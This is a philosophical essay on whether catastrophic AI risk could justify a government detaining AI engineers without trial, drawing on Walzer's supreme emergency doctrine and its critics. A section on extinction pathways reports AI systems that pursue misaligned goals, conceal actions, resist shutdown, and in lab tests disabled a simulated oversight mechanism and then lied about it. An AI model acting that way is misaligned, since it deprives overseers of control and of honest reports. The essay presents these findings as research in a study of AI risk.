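# Whether catastrophic AI risk can override basic rights as a supreme emergency

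## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Some people argue that the danger of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is grave enough to justify suspending rights that governments otherwise guarantee to everyone. The claim belongs to an old debate in political philosophy and human rights law about what a government may do in an emergency.

An invented case makes it concrete. A government comes to believe that a company's AI project could end humanity. Forty engineers know how to finish it. They have broken no law, they intend no harm, and most of them think the system will be safe. The police collect them from their homes, and the government holds them without charge or trial for as long as it thinks the danger lasts. Its defense runs like this:

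1. The harm, human extinction or something close to it, is grave enough to outweigh the engineers' right not to be locked up without trial.
2. The harm is near enough that the government has to act now.
3. The right stands in the way: the government cannot prevent the harm while respecting it.
4. Breaking the right would probably prevent the harm.
5. The government is entitled to judge all this, and to act on its own judgment.
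6. Therefore, the government may detain the engineers without trial.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If the harm is not grave, the government has jailed people over an ordinary industrial hazard, the kind it handles with inspections and fines. If the harm is grave but forty years away, there is time for legislation and safety research. If cutting the power to the company's data center would stop the project, nobody has to go to jail. If a rival company will finish the same system a month later, jailing the engineers gains humanity only a month.

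Unlike the other premises, the premise about entitlement concerns whoever holds the beliefs, not the danger itself. Suppose the other premises are true, and the person who has worked this out is a private citizen with the means to kidnap forty people. Even though he is right about the AI project, it does not follow that he may kidnap them.

The argument needs all five premises, so doubts about them compound. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only about 33 percent sure of all five (0.8 to the fifth power). This figure is only an illustration, because the premises probably aren't independent. A government that is right about how near the danger is may well be right about what would stop it, which would raise the figure.

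Several of the premises also mix a factual question with a moral one. How many people an AI system could kill is a question for people who study AI, but their expertise gives them no special authority on the moral question of whether any number of deaths is enough to permit detention without trial.

### Limiting, derogating and overriding

A basic right is a protection that every person has simply by being a person, such as freedom from torture, from arbitrary detention or from being killed. People do not earn it by being useful or harmless. Roughly, detention is arbitrary when it has no legal basis or no proper reason, or when the prisoner cannot challenge it before a judge.

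The rights floor is the set of basic rights that no policy or agreement may take away from anyone. Many AI policies leave these rights intact. For example, two states could agree to cap the computing power that companies use to train AI systems. But if there is a rights floor, the states may not agree to let their police torture people who exceed the cap.

A government can act against a right in several ways, and what it must show and what it owes afterwards depend largely on which one it intends.

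A limitation is a restriction that a treaty permits at any time, provided that it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Roughly, "necessary" means that no milder measure would work, and "proportionate" means that the burden is not excessive for the aim. A government that forbids engineers to publish a dangerous design restricts their freedom of expression. If the ban meets these conditions, it does not violate the treaty, even without an emergency.

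A derogation is a formal, temporary suspension of some of a state's treaty duties during a public emergency, under conditions set by the treaty. The state declares the emergency, tells the other parties which duties it is suspending, and resumes them when the emergency ends. A limitation, by contrast, restricts a right in ways the right itself allows, without suspending the state's duty to honor it.

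Overriding a right is more a moral notion than a legal one. It means acting against a right that still applies because something weightier is at stake. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard example in 1978. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone agrees that the hiker may do this but must pay the owner back, which would make no sense if the owner's right no longer applied. Someone who overrides a right therefore still wrongs its holder or owes them something. A government that overrides the engineers' right would owe them at least an explanation, release as soon as the danger passes, and compensation.

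A state might follow every legal step of a derogation and still treat people unjustly, and an override might be morally permissible but illegal. Overriding a right also differs from someone losing it. Many people think that an attacker loses some of his protection against force, so his victim may hit back without owing him anything. The engineers in the example attack nobody, so it is hard for the government to argue that they have lost their rights, and it appeals to an emergency instead.

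Someone who accepts the five premises can still accept that there is a rights floor. He can grant that the engineers keep their right throughout and hold that the government may act against it this once. A large part of the dispute is whether a rights floor still counts as one if it can be overridden when the stakes are high enough.

### Justification and excuse

A minister who has to answer for the detentions might offer a justification, claiming that she did the right thing, all things considered. Or she might offer an excuse, conceding that she did wrong but asking for less blame because an aide had forged the intelligence or because she panicked after four days without sleep.

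It matters whether the minister offers a justification or an excuse. If the detentions were justified, the guards were right to lock the doors, and another minister may do the same if the same facts recur. If she merely has an excuse, a guard who knows the truth should let the engineers go, and nobody can cite the episode as a precedent. Excuses also apply only after the fact, so a legislature cannot sensibly authorize officials to panic. Anyone who proposes in advance that a government should be able to detain AI engineers therefore needs a justification, and "may" in the argument's conclusion means that the detentions would be justified.

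In a harder, intermediate case, the minister had excellent evidence but the project was in fact harmless. Philosophers who judge acts by the available evidence would call the detentions justified, while those who judge by the facts would call them wrong but excusable. With AI, we may never learn whether the project was dangerous. If the government stops it and humanity survives, that is what we would expect whether the detentions worked or there had never been any danger.

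### Consequentialism and deontology

How much the five premises have to establish depends on what one thinks makes an act right. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that leads to the best results or, where the results are uncertain, the best results on average. On this view, rights matter because respecting them usually makes things go better. A simple calculation then favors the government. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves some 8,000 lives in expectation (8,000,000,000 × 0.000001), which seems to far outweigh forty people's liberty. But a careful consequentialist would also consider that frightened engineers might move their work abroad or underground, and that later governments might copy the method for worse reasons.

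Deontologists hold that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they would produce more good. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. Philosophers call a rule against such treatment a constraint. It applies even when breaking it would prevent several other people from breaking it.

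Strict deontologists reject the premise about gravity for any right that a constraint protects, however many lives are at stake. Threshold deontologists think that constraints hold until the harm to be averted passes some very high level. The AI argument is aimed mainly at people with views like theirs, since consequentialists don't need an emergency to set a right aside.

### How AI might cause human extinction

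Extinction-level AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people, or permanently removes human control. Most accounts of how this could happen involve people losing control of AI systems or misusing them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large international group of experts, describes loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It names three factors: the systems' ability to undermine control, their propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the access to do damage.

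The propensity is the least intuitive of these. Developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may learn to pursue something else, which researchers call misalignment. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly. A capable system with the wrong goal might conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is switched off. Similar behavior has appeared on a small scale in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Extinction could follow if a far more powerful system treated people as an obstacle or took over resources they need to live.

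People can also lose control of AI without any such struggle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include cases where AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them and cases where people passively cede control and have no clear way to regain it.

In cases of misuse, people direct the system toward the harm. The most common example is biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A misuse disaster, even a terrible epidemic, would be extinction-level only if it killed nearly everyone. The two routes can also overlap, since a person might deliberately set an AI system loose.

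Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes these figures for comparison with its own audience.

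Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind estimates of existential risk from AI. He found two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that "we can always just turn off our AIs", while those in the other see future AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Forty-three percent of the whole sample agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some respondents must hold both views. Only about one in ten invitees took part, and most of the safety researchers came through a single AI safety fellowship, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to expert opinion.

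By 2026 the worry was common inside the AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. In September the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support such figures. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, argued that lottery odds are based on a known distribution, but nobody has a set of past extinctions to count, so a figure like 10 percent reflects how confident a person feels. He did not conclude that the danger is unreal, and he thought it worth studying even if the odds are minuscule.

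In a speech on the Senate floor on December 2, 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and called for a law to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Some weeks earlier, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) had warned in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

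## Walzer's doctrine of supreme emergency and its critics

Frazier's worry about officials who invoke emergencies too freely is familiar from the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) called "emergency" and "crisis" cant words, used to prepare people's minds for brutality. But he thought that a few emergencies are real, and that in those a government may deliberately kill innocent people. His account is the best-known attempt to say how grave and how near a danger must be before a government may override a basic right.

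The right in question is civilians' protection from deliberate attack in wartime, which philosophers call civilian immunity. Under the traditional rules of war, soldiers may bomb an arms factory even if they foresee that some people living nearby will die, provided those deaths are not excessive, but they may not target those people to frighten the enemy into surrender.

### The two conditions

Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill. In 1939 Churchill, then the minister in charge of Britain's navy, wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore. He called Britain's situation a supreme emergency. Walzer disagrees, because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and the British were hoping for a quick victory, not trying to escape defeat. The navy laid the mines on April 8, 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next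 day. Germany kept its ore supply and occupied Norway for the rest of the war.

The phrase "supreme emergency" began as an exaggeration, and Walzer tries to make it precise with two conditions. The danger must be imminent, which rules out a government's fear that a monstrous enemy may arise in thirty years. It must also be "of an unusual and horrifying kind", which rules out the imminent loss of a war over a border province.

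Walzer does not think desperation alone is enough to justify killing the innocent, though many people do. The British politician Stanley Baldwin wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall, about to die, will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that people in that position sometimes accept death rather than kill the innocent, and that we often say it is their duty. Whether a leader must accept defeat on behalf of a whole country depends on what defeat would bring, which could range from lost territory, heavy reparations or a change of government to the murder of millions. Walzer takes Nazism as his model of a danger that is bad enough.

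Nazism threatened most of Europe. Walzer asks whether a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would also be a supreme emergency, and he answers yes, with some hesitation. He finds this hard to justify, because a person whose life is in danger may not kill a bystander to save himself. If a nation may kill bystanders because it contains more people than it would have to kill, then large nations have a wider license than small ones, and he doubts that they do. He settles on the idea that people can live in a world where murders happen, but a world where someone massacres or enslaves whole peoples is unbearable. He says the survival and freedom of political communities are the highest values of international society.

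Walzer developed this argument in *Emergency ethics* (1988), a lecture at the US Air Force Academy. He argues that a community connects its members to their ancestors and to people not yet born. If an enemy destroys it, a way of life disappears along with the individuals. The only greater loss he can imagine is the destruction of humanity.

### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main case is Britain's bombing campaign in the Second World War. In June 1940, the month France fell, British aircrews had orders to identify and aim at particular targets. In November, after a German raid on Coventry, their commanders told them to aim at the center of a city. By early 1942 they were ordered to aim at built-up areas rather than targets such as dockyards or aircraft factories. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, recommended working-class housing as the main target and thought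 the raids could make a third of Germans homeless by 1943.

Part of the reason was technical. British bombers could operate effectively only at night, when crews could reliably hit nothing smaller than a fairly large city. According to a 1941 study, about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or just over a fifth of all the planes sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it.

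Walzer rejects two popular defenses of the raids. One was reprisal, but a reprisal is meant to make the enemy stop, and Churchill had no interest in a mutual truce. The other was revenge. The people with most to avenge were less eager for it. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of people in barely bombed rural parts of northern England wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 percent in central London.

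Walzer takes the military case for bombing German cities seriously. From the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, German armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon. Walzer argues that if the chance of ever defeating Germany would have fallen sharply without raids on cities, a leader had to wager a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory. He doesn't put numbers on the probabilities, but he thinks the case for the raids was stronger the more certain a German victory looked without them. The leader must also have looked hard for alternatives and taken the best advice available, and her fear must not be hysterical or self-serving.

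By July 1942 this case no longer held. Churchill remarked that month that bombing had been Britain's answer when it fought alone, and that Russian resistance and American help had since opened other possibilities, but he continued the raids. They killed some 300,000 Germans in all, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. The large majority of the civilians died after the emergency was over. The Allies bombed Dresden in February 1945, when the war was nearly won. Walzer puts the death toll there at about 100,000, but a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that at most 25,000 people died.

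Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, defended the later raids by arguing that they would shorten the war and so save lives on balance. Walzer doubts this, since many experts think that concentrating on targets such as oil refineries would have ended the war sooner. But he would reject the argument even if Harris had his facts right. On his view, a government may kill civilians only to prevent a disaster to a political community, not merely because more people will live as a result.

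Walzer applies the same test to Hiroshima. The atomic bomb that the United States dropped there on August 6, 1945 had killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year, but it looked almost merciful compared with continuing the war. President Truman's advisers expected that an invasion of Japan might cause a million more American casualties, and Japanese losses would have been much higher. The battle for Okinawa that spring had caused almost 80,000 American casualties, and nearly the whole Japanese garrison of 120,000 had died. The United States would also have continued firebombing Japan, and a single raid on Tokyo in March had killed an estimated 100,000 people.

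Walzer answers that the Americans were counting deaths they themselves were threatening to cause. British leaders in 1940 could argue that if they did not bomb cities, the Nazis would win and slaughter their opponents. The Americans argued that if they did not drop the atomic bomb, they would invade Japan and go on burning its cities. They had to do these things only because they insisted on unconditional surrender. Walzer thinks they should never have demanded that of Japan, whose rulers he considers more ordinary aggressors than the Nazis, and that they owed the Japanese an attempt to negotiate first. On this reasoning, a government cannot claim a supreme emergency if it could remove the danger by giving up an aim it had no need to pursue.

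Work on the atomic bomb began in response to another emergency. Many of the physicists who pressed President Roosevelt to build the bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 it emerged that German scientists had made little progress. That ended the emergency, but by then politicians controlled the project, and the work continued.

One can accept Walzer's conditions and still conclude that his best case, the bombing of Germany, does not meet them. Bomber Command was at its weakest in the two years when Walzer would have let it attack cities. It is also doubtful that Britain faced extermination or enslavement, as the philosopher Stephen Nathanson has objected. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, agrees and regards the whole campaign as an atrocity.

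Walzer himself also stretched the condition of imminence. In the chapter after the one on supreme emergency, he wrote that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency "a permanent condition", and he treated nuclear deterrence, the threat to kill millions in reply to an attack, as a way to cope with it. This is a limited concession, because a threat kills nobody unless someone carries it out. But a permanent emergency fits badly with a doctrine meant for rare and desperate moments.

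### Dirty hands

Walzer thinks that German civilians kept their rights even though they lived under Hitler, and even in the emergency. To test whether someone is quietly discounting the victims, he supposes that the plan had instead required the deliberate slaughter of civilians in occupied French cities. Most people would find this much harder to approve, yet French and German civilians have the same immunity from attack.

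A leader who orders the bombing in a supreme emergency therefore does what she ought to do and also commits a crime. Walzer calls this the problem of dirty hands, which he set out in a 1973 essay. He argued there that nobody governs for long without having to do wrong for the community's sake, and that we would not want leaders who put their own innocence first. The bombing overrides its victims' rights, as the hiker overrides the cabin owner's. But the hiker can pay for the furniture he burns, while a government cannot compensate the people it kills, so the leader is left with guilt.

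Calo (2009), in *Torture, Necessity, and Supreme Emergency*, stresses that Walzer treats necessity as a moral notion, not a legal one. The law still forbids the act, and necessity does not excuse the leader from punishment, though judgment waits until the emergency is over. Walzer is vague about who should judge. In 1973 he wrote that, short of a priest, there is no authority to whom we could give the task. His main historical example of a reckoning is mild. After the war, Harris did not get the seat in the House of Lords that other senior commanders received.

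Primoratz thinks the air of paradox is unnecessary. In a true moral dilemma, both options are equally wrong and nothing settles the choice. In an ordinary moral conflict, one duty outweighs the other, and the person who acts on it regrets overriding the other duty but has acted rightly, all things considered. Primoratz places supreme emergency among the ordinary conflicts, which would make the leader fully justified. Walzer has not always claimed full justification. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, quotes a later essay in which Walzer wrote that in rare cases one might find excuses for terrorism, though not justify it.

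### Rawls, Toner, Orend and Primoratz

The American political philosopher John Rawls adopted Walzer's exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) and reached the same verdicts on Britain and Hiroshima. He put more emphasis on what a Nazi victory would have meant for civilized life everywhere and for constitutional democracy in Europe. He also dated the emergency less strictly, allowing that it might have lasted until the Battle of Stalingrad ended in February 1943. On Benbaji's reading, both Walzer and Rawls would have permitted the early raids even if the Nazis had fully obeyed the rules of war, because what matters is the regime the Nazis would have set up after winning.

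Christopher Toner (2005), in *Just war and the supreme emergency exemption*, offers a different reading of Walzer, in which the danger is to morality itself. Moral rules depend on a shared practice of keeping them. If obeying one rule would destroy that practice, people may suspend the rule to save the rest. Walzer encourages this reading when he writes that some disasters would devalue morality. But it fits poorly with the idea of dirty hands, because if the rule is suspended, it is unclear why anyone who breaks it should feel guilty. Primoratz finds the idea of a threat to morality unintelligible. He points out that even in Nazi and Soviet camps, inmates and guards kept thinking about right and wrong and acting accordingly.

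The philosopher Brian Orend describes supreme emergency as a moral tragedy, in which a government does wrong whether it kills enemy civilians or allows the slaughter of its own. Since no option is morally permissible, Orend thinks the government will act on the instinct to survive. He compares it to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderer. The man acts wrongly, but we may excuse him if he acted out of terror.

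Primoratz has a good reply to this. A soldier under fire might act from animal terror, but cabinets and general staffs decide whether to bomb cities, usually after long discussion. Churchill's government weighed the options and knew what it was doing. Duress can therefore excuse few of the people the doctrine concerns. The same idea of tragedy appeals to pacifists, and Parkin uses it to answer the charge that a pacifist must allow killing when a whole community is in danger.

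Orend does not leave the desperate government without guidance. He gives it five rules in *The Morality of War* (2006):

1. It must treat the extreme measure as a last resort.
2. It must declare publicly what it intends to do.
3. It must appeal to other countries for help.
4. It must act in order to survive and for no other purpose.
5. The measure must have a reasonable probability of success.

Orend presents these five rules as rules of prudence, since on his view nothing the government does can be morally right. Most of them are hard to defend as prudence. Suppose a country faces certain destruction and its only remaining measure would kill thousands of foreigners for a 1 percent chance of survival. A purely prudent government would take the chance, because the country has nothing to lose. Only someone who gives weight to the foreigners' lives has a reason to forbid it, and that reason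 is moral. A purely prudent government would also often avoid a public declaration, because it may warn the enemy. Only the rule about purpose looks like plain prudence, since a country that wants to survive does well to aim at surviving. The other four are sensible, but they make more sense as moral rules, and if they are moral rules, Orend has to give up his claim that morality can no longer guide the government.

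Primoratz keeps the structure of Walzer's doctrine but sets a higher threshold. He would allow attacks on civilians only to prevent what he calls a moral disaster, meaning the extermination of an entire people or its violent expulsion from its land. Loss of political independence does not qualify. Enslavement does not qualify either, because enslaved people can still hope for freedom, whereas extermination is final. He includes expulsion because a people that loses its homeland can seldom carry on its way of life.

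Primoratz's other change, which may matter more in practice, is to require stronger evidence. Walzer lets a leader wager when she cannot know what will work. Primoratz thinks Walzer considers the horror of the threat but overlooks that of the remedy. He holds that even in a desperate plight, a government may attack only if it has very strong reasons to believe both that the attack will work and that nothing else will. This standard would have ruled out the bombing, given the evidence in 1940. Churchill said that year that the bombers alone offered the means of victory, but Walzer concedes that nobody was entitled to such certainty.

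### Communities and numbers

The Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman pressed the question that had troubled Walzer, why the survival of a community should matter more than the number of people who die. Benbaji illustrates it with two imaginary countries. A large, aggressive state is about to exterminate a small, decent one, and threatens nobody else. The small country can save itself only with weapons of mass destruction, which would kill more innocent people than the country has inhabitants. Most defenders of the exemption would allow this, so they cannot be justifying the exemption as the lesser evil, at least if evil is measured by the number of innocent dead.

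Statman thinks that people who accept the exemption are relying on self-defense, where numbers matter less. For example, a person may kill ten murderers to save her own life. This would also explain why the exemption seems not to cover natural disasters: the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York onto Libya, however many New Yorkers it would save. A loosely similar idea appears in international law, where the International Court of Justice could not decide in 1996 whether a state may use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defense, with its survival at stake. But Statman concludes that the argument fails because self-defense permits force only against people who are responsible for a threat, and a German street cleaner or a German child bears no responsibility for what Hitler does. The exemption is therefore unjustified if self-defense is its only possible basis.

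Benbaji defends the lesser-evil argument by considering more than the number of deaths. He argues that some murders are worse than others because the killer denies that his victims have any moral worth and thinks he is improving the world by removing them. On this view, the extermination of the small country could be a greater evil than its leaders' killing of a larger number of people without such contempt. The reply fits the Nazis well, but it ties the exemption to the murderer's state of mind. The victims might not care so much about that, since the dead in the larger country have lost just as much.

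A more natural defense is that communities matter because of what they do for individuals. Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, reads Walzer as holding that a community forms people's identities and moral outlook, so its destruction deprives each of them of something they have the strongest interest in keeping. This answers the charge that Walzer values communities above people, but it doesn't fully answer Statman. Suppose a government can save a nation of two million only by killing three million people scattered across larger countries, none of which would collapse. The three million have identities and interests too. To justify killing them, the defender must hold that losing one's community along with one's life is much worse than losing one's life alone.

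### Whether an enemy could use the same argument

If the survival of political communities justifies the exemption, it should be open to any community, including an enemy. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the doctrine is neutral in this way, and whether the stakes have to be the end of a society or of a whole civilization. This choice affects who can claim the exemption. A German general in early 1945 could have said that his country's survival and freedom were in danger, but he could hardly have said that civilization depended on a German victory.

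Walzer's argument about Hiroshima provides part of an answer. The general's government could have ended the danger by surrendering and giving up its conquests, so it could not justifiably plead necessity. That answer would fail if the victors really intended to exterminate the Germans. Anyone who grants the exemption to peoples threatened with extermination should then grant it to the Germans too.

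Waldron suggests that Walzer was thinking aloud rather than proposing to amend the laws of war. On this reading, Walzer was considering what happens, and what should happen, when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make restraint workable have failed. An enemy who cites the doctrine as a license would then be misunderstanding it, as would a friendly government that wants to write it into a statute.

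C.A.J. Coady asks why states should have the exemption when other groups do not. Walzer allowed terror bombing by a state but condemned terrorism by insurgents, even against totalitarian regimes. Yet some insurgents have as much right as any government to speak for a political community. Coady also asks whether the exemption should cover huge corporations on which many livelihoods depend, or individuals in desperate danger. Toner likewise argues that the exemption implies that individuals may kill innocent people in supreme emergencies, which he counts as a significant drawback. Each extension makes the exemption more common, though much of its appeal came from its rarity.

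When Walzer reprinted an essay on terrorism in 2004, he added a concession that terrorism by a non-state group might be justifiable against a threat of genocide, although no recent terrorists had faced one. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends him against the charge of inconsistency and thinks the doctrine is narrow enough to be safe. Primoratz answers the objection by replacing states with peoples, so that a stateless people facing extermination has the same claim as a recognized country, and a corporation has none. This seems the best solution, but it is incomplete because a people cannot make decisions, so somebody has to act in its name.

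### Rejecting the exemption altogether

Coady concludes more simply that nobody should have the exemption. Nathanson agrees, partly because he doubts people can apply the conditions honestly. Walzer sometimes describes the danger broadly, as a threat to everything decent in our lives, and sometimes narrowly, as the enslavement or extermination of a nation. The broad description depends too much on how people feel. Many Americans felt after September 11, 2001 that their civilization was in danger, and supporters of Osama bin Laden probably felt the same about theirs. The narrow description is clearer, but Nathanson expects people facing a lesser disaster to ignore it. If so, it is safer to treat civilian immunity as absolute.

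Primoratz accepts the point about the broad description. He gives less weight to the danger of misuse, since people can misapply any moral rule, and he thinks that slippery-slope arguments weaken as the harm from keeping the rule grows. It is hard to believe that a people on the verge of extermination, having met every condition, should accept its fate because others might later abuse the precedent. But this reply works only for a people that really has met every condition. Nathanson worries mainly about the much larger number who will think they have, and an absolute rule might save more innocent people than a narrow exception, even if it gives the wrong answer in a few cases.

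### What a new candidate would have to meet

These philosophers all had the killing of civilians in mind, and a lesser wrong might call for a lesser emergency. Taken as they stand, their versions would make quite different demands on a government that claimed to face a new supreme emergency:

- Walzer would require an imminent danger that a political community will suffer massacre, enslavement or something comparable. The government must have no other reasonable way out, though it may act without knowing that its measure will work. It has to stop when the danger passes and accept that it has done wrong.
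- Rawls would ask for an evil on the scale of Nazism, one that threatens civilized life and constitutional democracy.
- On Toner's reading of Walzer, the government would have to show that keeping the rule would destroy people's ability to live by moral rules at all. A high death toll would not show this by itself.
- Orend would require a threat to the country's survival and compliance with his five rules. The most he could offer the government is an excuse, so it could not rely on his version when planning ahead.
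- Primoratz would require the imminent extermination or expulsion of an entire people, together with very strong evidence that the measure will work and that nothing else will.
- Benbaji's defense needs an enemy who treats its victims as worthless, which leaves out any danger that nobody intends.
- Statman would ask whether the people whom the government means to harm are themselves responsible for the threat. If they are not, he sees no basis for the exemption.
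- Coady and Nathanson would refuse any request to kill the innocent, whatever the danger.

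## Whether AI risk meets the conditions of a supreme emergency

Walzer wrote about countries at war with a murderous enemy. A government that wants to jail AI engineers has no such enemy, but it could try to show that the danger from AI is as grave and as near as the one Britain faced in 1940, that no milder measure will work, and that jailing the engineers won't do more harm than the danger itself.

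### Gravity

Human extinction is grave enough for anyone who accepts the supreme emergency doctrine. It would destroy every political community, and Walzer considers it worse than the loss of any single one.

Philosophers disagree about why human extinction would be bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, so it would not be bad if it happened because everyone freely chose not to have children. On further-loss views, it is also bad that nobody comes afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the difference between 99 percent and 100 percent of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying.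 Walzer is also closer to the further-loss views, since he values a community partly for connecting its members to people not yet born.

A government need not settle this, because an AI system that killed everyone would cause some eight billion early deaths, which meets the gravity condition on either view. It would also be unwise to rest the case on the lost future. Some further-loss theorists calculate that the galaxy could hold 10^45 people per century, most of them digital. With numbers that large, even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any right, and the gravity condition no longer excludes anything.

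Permanent loss of human control is a harder case because it could mean very different futures. AI systems might confine people or force them to work. That would be enslavement, which Walzer counts among the threats that can create a supreme emergency. Primoratz excludes enslavement because the enslaved can still hope for freedom. If the loss of control is permanent, they have no such hope, so by his reasoning he should count this kind of enslavement too.

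In the mildest form of loss of control, people might hand over one decision after another to AI until they could not take them back, but still live long and comfortable lives. They would have lost something important, as a nation does when it becomes a province of a tolerant empire. But few people would bomb a city to prevent that, and Primoratz excludes the loss of political independence. It seems best to judge loss of control by what happens to the people who live under it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction and severe disempowerment in one question, so its figures don't show how many respondents feared the worst outcomes.

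### Nearness and the last chance to act

The nearness of a danger matters for two reasons, even though a death in ten years is as bad as a death tomorrow. First, the evidence for a near danger is usually stronger. In the summer of 1940, nobody had to speculate about whether German armies could conquer a country. Second, a near danger leaves no time for milder measures.

In war, the last chance to prevent a catastrophe usually comes when the catastrophe is imminent, so Walzer could use "imminence" to cover both. With AI, that chance may pass long before anyone could call the catastrophe imminent. If thieves copied a dangerous model to computers in fifty countries, for example, no government could recall it, even if the harm took another five years to arrive.

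This suggests replacing the imminence test with one that lets a government act when it faces its last chance to prevent a harm, however distant the harm is. One could call this moral imminence, because it depends on when the government must decide. A familiar example from criminal law supports this test. A kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar and tells her he will kill her on Sunday. On Wednesday he falls asleep beside her with a knife in his belt, and she knows she won't get another opportunity. Most people think she may attack him then, and it would be odd to make her wait until the danger is imminent and she can no longer prevent it.

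But the captive has excellent evidence, since she has heard the threat and the door is locked. If she only suspected that a neighbor planned to kidnap her next year, the fact that tonight was her last chance to stop him would not help her case. The last-chance test can replace imminence as proof that alternatives are exhausted, but it provides no evidence that the threat is real.

The test is also easy to abuse. In 1914 German generals argued for war partly because they expected that within two or three years Russia's army would be too strong to beat. They treated that summer as a last chance, and the war they helped to start destroyed the German Empire. Each new AI model offers several apparent last chances: before the company trains it, before its staff start using it, and before the company releases it to the public. Anyone who invokes the test should have to say what will become impossible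 if the government waits, and why, and to produce the evidence of danger that the nearness of a threat would normally provide.

### How near the danger is

The most alarming forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

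They were reacting mainly to a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. If so, AI has begun helping to build better AI, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement.

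Outsiders cannot check the best of this evidence. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted what METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. The estimate could still be right, but a court could hardly let a government imprison people on evidence that a private company had redacted.

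The forecasts have also moved a lot. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the November update, the group inferred a speedup from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4 percent chance.

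Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a person jailed because of a forecast made in November could reasonably ask what it will be in February. The forecast dates are also for a capability, not a catastrophe. Predicting a catastrophe from them requires the further assumption that companies will not have learned to control such systems by then. Lifland and colleagues believe this, and many researchers would agree, but the acceleration figures do not show it.

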